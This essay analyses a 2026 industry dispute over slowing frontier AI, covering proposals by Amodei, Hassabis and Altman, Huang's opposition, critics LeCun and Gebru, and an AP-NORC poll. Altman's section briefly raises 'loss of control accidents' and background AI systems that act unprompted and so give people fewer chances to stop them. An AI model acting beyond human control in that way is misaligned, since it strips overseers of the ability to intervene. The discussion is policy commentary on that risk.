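|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a model's release |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator | An industry-funded body under government oversight would start with voluntary reviews |
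| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international forum would use access to models and markets as leverage |

Of the three proposals, Amodei's agency would be the hardest for an American company to ignore. Only Altman's forum is also designed for other countries. All three, at least in outline, concentrate on models that developers release or sell, so they might not have covered OpenAI's prototype, just as Huang's release rule did not. This gap is understandable, because Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By September, Amodei wanted evaluators to examine training too, while Huang was still talking mainly about release.

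Rivals were unusually polite about Hassabis's plan. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees that third parties should test" AI systems, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. The heads of the leading developers had therefore been moving towards agreement for two months before Dreamforce. If a rift with Huang was growing, it was mostly because their views had changed while his stayed much the same.

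### Altman on public fear

Altman spoke to Benioff later on the day of the keynote. *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) cites a BBC report that this was his first public appearance since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted wide attention. When Benioff asked what was behind the alarm of the past few days, Altman answered that the models had advanced further and faster than people expected. He said that ChatGPT's first model "could barely carry on a conversation", whereas models now wrote complicated software and proved Millennium Prize problems.

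He named two large dangers: "a loss of control accident" or some other serious failure, and the concentration of power. He described a fear that some AI companies "could get too much power", influence the economy unduly and impose their own outlook on everyone else. He thought the world was "right to be afraid of this".

In Constantin's account, "this" refers to the power of AI companies. The Guardian and Huxiu apply the remark to loss of control as well, which is probably fair to Altman's general view, since he had named both dangers. But many people who saw only the words "The world is right to be afraid" would have thought he meant machines out of control, when he was talking about the power of companies like OpenAI, which he heads.

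A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. If the leading developers agreed to slow down together, they would have more time for alignment, but the agreement might also protect their position. Open models, which Huang favours, spread power more widely, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a dangerous one would be harder to control. According to Huxiu, Altman warned that open models would catch up with the most harmful abilities of frontier models sooner than people assumed.

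Altman also described a future stage of AI, which he called the third. In the first stage, a person asks and the system answers. In the second, a person sets a long task and an agent carries it out. In the third, the system runs in the background and starts work before anyone asks. His audience could reasonably have found this useful but also alarming, because a system that chooses when to act gives people fewer chances to stop it. Altman called for a "new level of rigor" in monitoring and security, according to the Guardian.

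### LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun is the best-known AI researcher among those who rejected Amodei's warning. He mocked it by recalling Amodei's old fears about GPT-2. LeCun has argued for years that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, so he thinks people overestimate the danger partly because they overestimate the technology.

Huang can hardly share LeCun's reason for opposing a slowdown. He told Dreamforce that AI was a new industrial revolution, and Nvidia earns most of its money from the chips that run these models. The two men hold nearly opposite views of how powerful AI is becoming. Each new leap in capability weakens LeCun's case, but Huang expects such leaps and thinks engineers can make them safe.

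Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in 2020, says AI companies stoke fears of extinction "to avoid discussing actual harms, like autonomous weapons". Slashdot takes the quotation from Wired. Huang, who wants the public to be less afraid of AI companies' products, also suspects the people giving the warnings of ulterior motives. Gebru, however, wants the public to look harder at what those products already do.

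Her objection makes a good point about attention, since a legislature has time for only a few AI bills. It is less convincing as an account of September 2026, when people were arguing about an attack that had already happened to a company. Autonomous weapons and runaway agents also both raise the problem of keeping control of a machine that acts by itself, so some of the same safeguards could help with both.

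Amodei's critics had at least four different reasons for rejecting his essay, including Michael Burry's objection that the slowdown was self-serving. A headline that presents the dispute as two-sided can include only one of these reasons.

### Disputes that cross the two camps

Huang and Amodei agree on more than most of the headlines indicate. Both want developers to test their models and hold back unsafe ones, and both want businesses to use much more AI. Huang does not object to every warning about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quotes his answer in March to a question about Anthropic's difficult contract talks with the Pentagon: "Warning is good, scaring is less good". The two men disagree about whether faster frontier development makes AI less safe, whether anyone should be able to overrule a developer, and how seriously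 to take the risk of catastrophe.

The industry did not have two fixed camps, since companies lined up differently on open models. On 24 July Huang argued that such models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter, "Open Weights and American AI ...", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one.

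Three companies whose leaders backed at least part of Amodei's essay in September had signed Huang's letter seven weeks earlier. A company can, without hypocrisy, support open models and still want the frontier to advance more slowly. But the two positions become harder to hold together over time. If closed developers slow down and open ones do not, the open models catch up, and any safety gained from the slowdown depends on people outside the agreement.

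People within companies also disagreed. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Meta employees were among those who signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". Their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later opposed the plan for a joint standards body under federal oversight.

Despite the statement's title, its signatories asked only that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Somebody who thought September 2026 was too early for a slowdown could have signed it. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming explosion in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said developers had to coordinate to survive.

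President Trump was Huang's most powerful ally against a slowdown, but his administration was less united than his phone call to Huang made it seem, and it opposed new rules less consistently than Huang did. *Behind the Curtain* reported that officials admitted privately in July that they could not leave AI alone entirely. Fears about cyberattacks had already driven them to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

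Altman and Amodei disagreed about whether a company's restraint should depend on its rivals. The two-sided picture is most accurate on the question of whether frontier AI development should slow down, where the heads of several leading developers opposed the head of the company that sells them most of their chips. That disagreement was closer to a dispute between AI developers and their main supplier than to a split across all of Silicon Valley, though Meta does not fit well on the developers' side.

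### What the public thought

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Even if everyone in the last two groups agreed with Huang, only about a third of adults would support him.

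The poll also asked what the government should treat as important:

| Aim for the US government | Adults who call it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 |
| Protecting the country's workers | About 8 in 10 |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half |
| Competing with China | Slightly fewer than half, or about half |

Competition with China ranks low, which is awkward for Trump because he gives it as a reason for rejecting a slowdown. Human control ranks high, and the people who want the government to ensure it are unlikely to be satisfied with Huang's position that each company should decide for itself.

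But respondents could call every aim important without giving anything up. The figures do not show how many would still want more control over AI if that control delayed a new medicine or raised the price of a service they use. They also do not show support for Amodei's plan, because the reported questions did not describe it.

Concern about AI crossed party lines but had not helped either party much. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought Democrats or Republicans had an advantage on the issue.

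The poll gives little support, at least among the public, to Gebru's argument that talk of extinction drives out concern about more immediate harms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) lists protecting workers and keeping human control of AI together in its summary of the results. If Gebru's argument held for the public, protecting workers should have ranked well below keeping control. Companies and legislators may still neglect the more immediate harms, but a poll of the public cannot measure that.

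People can also mean different things by "developing too fast." To Amodei, it means that developers are improving frontier models faster than they can make them safe. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was worried about his job and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

Amodei's plan would not help Theusch much, because businesses could keep using existing models. Huang expects AI to create more jobs than it removes, but he gave no timetable that a 58-year-old could plan around. Both men want businesses to adopt AI quickly, which is what worries Theusch most.
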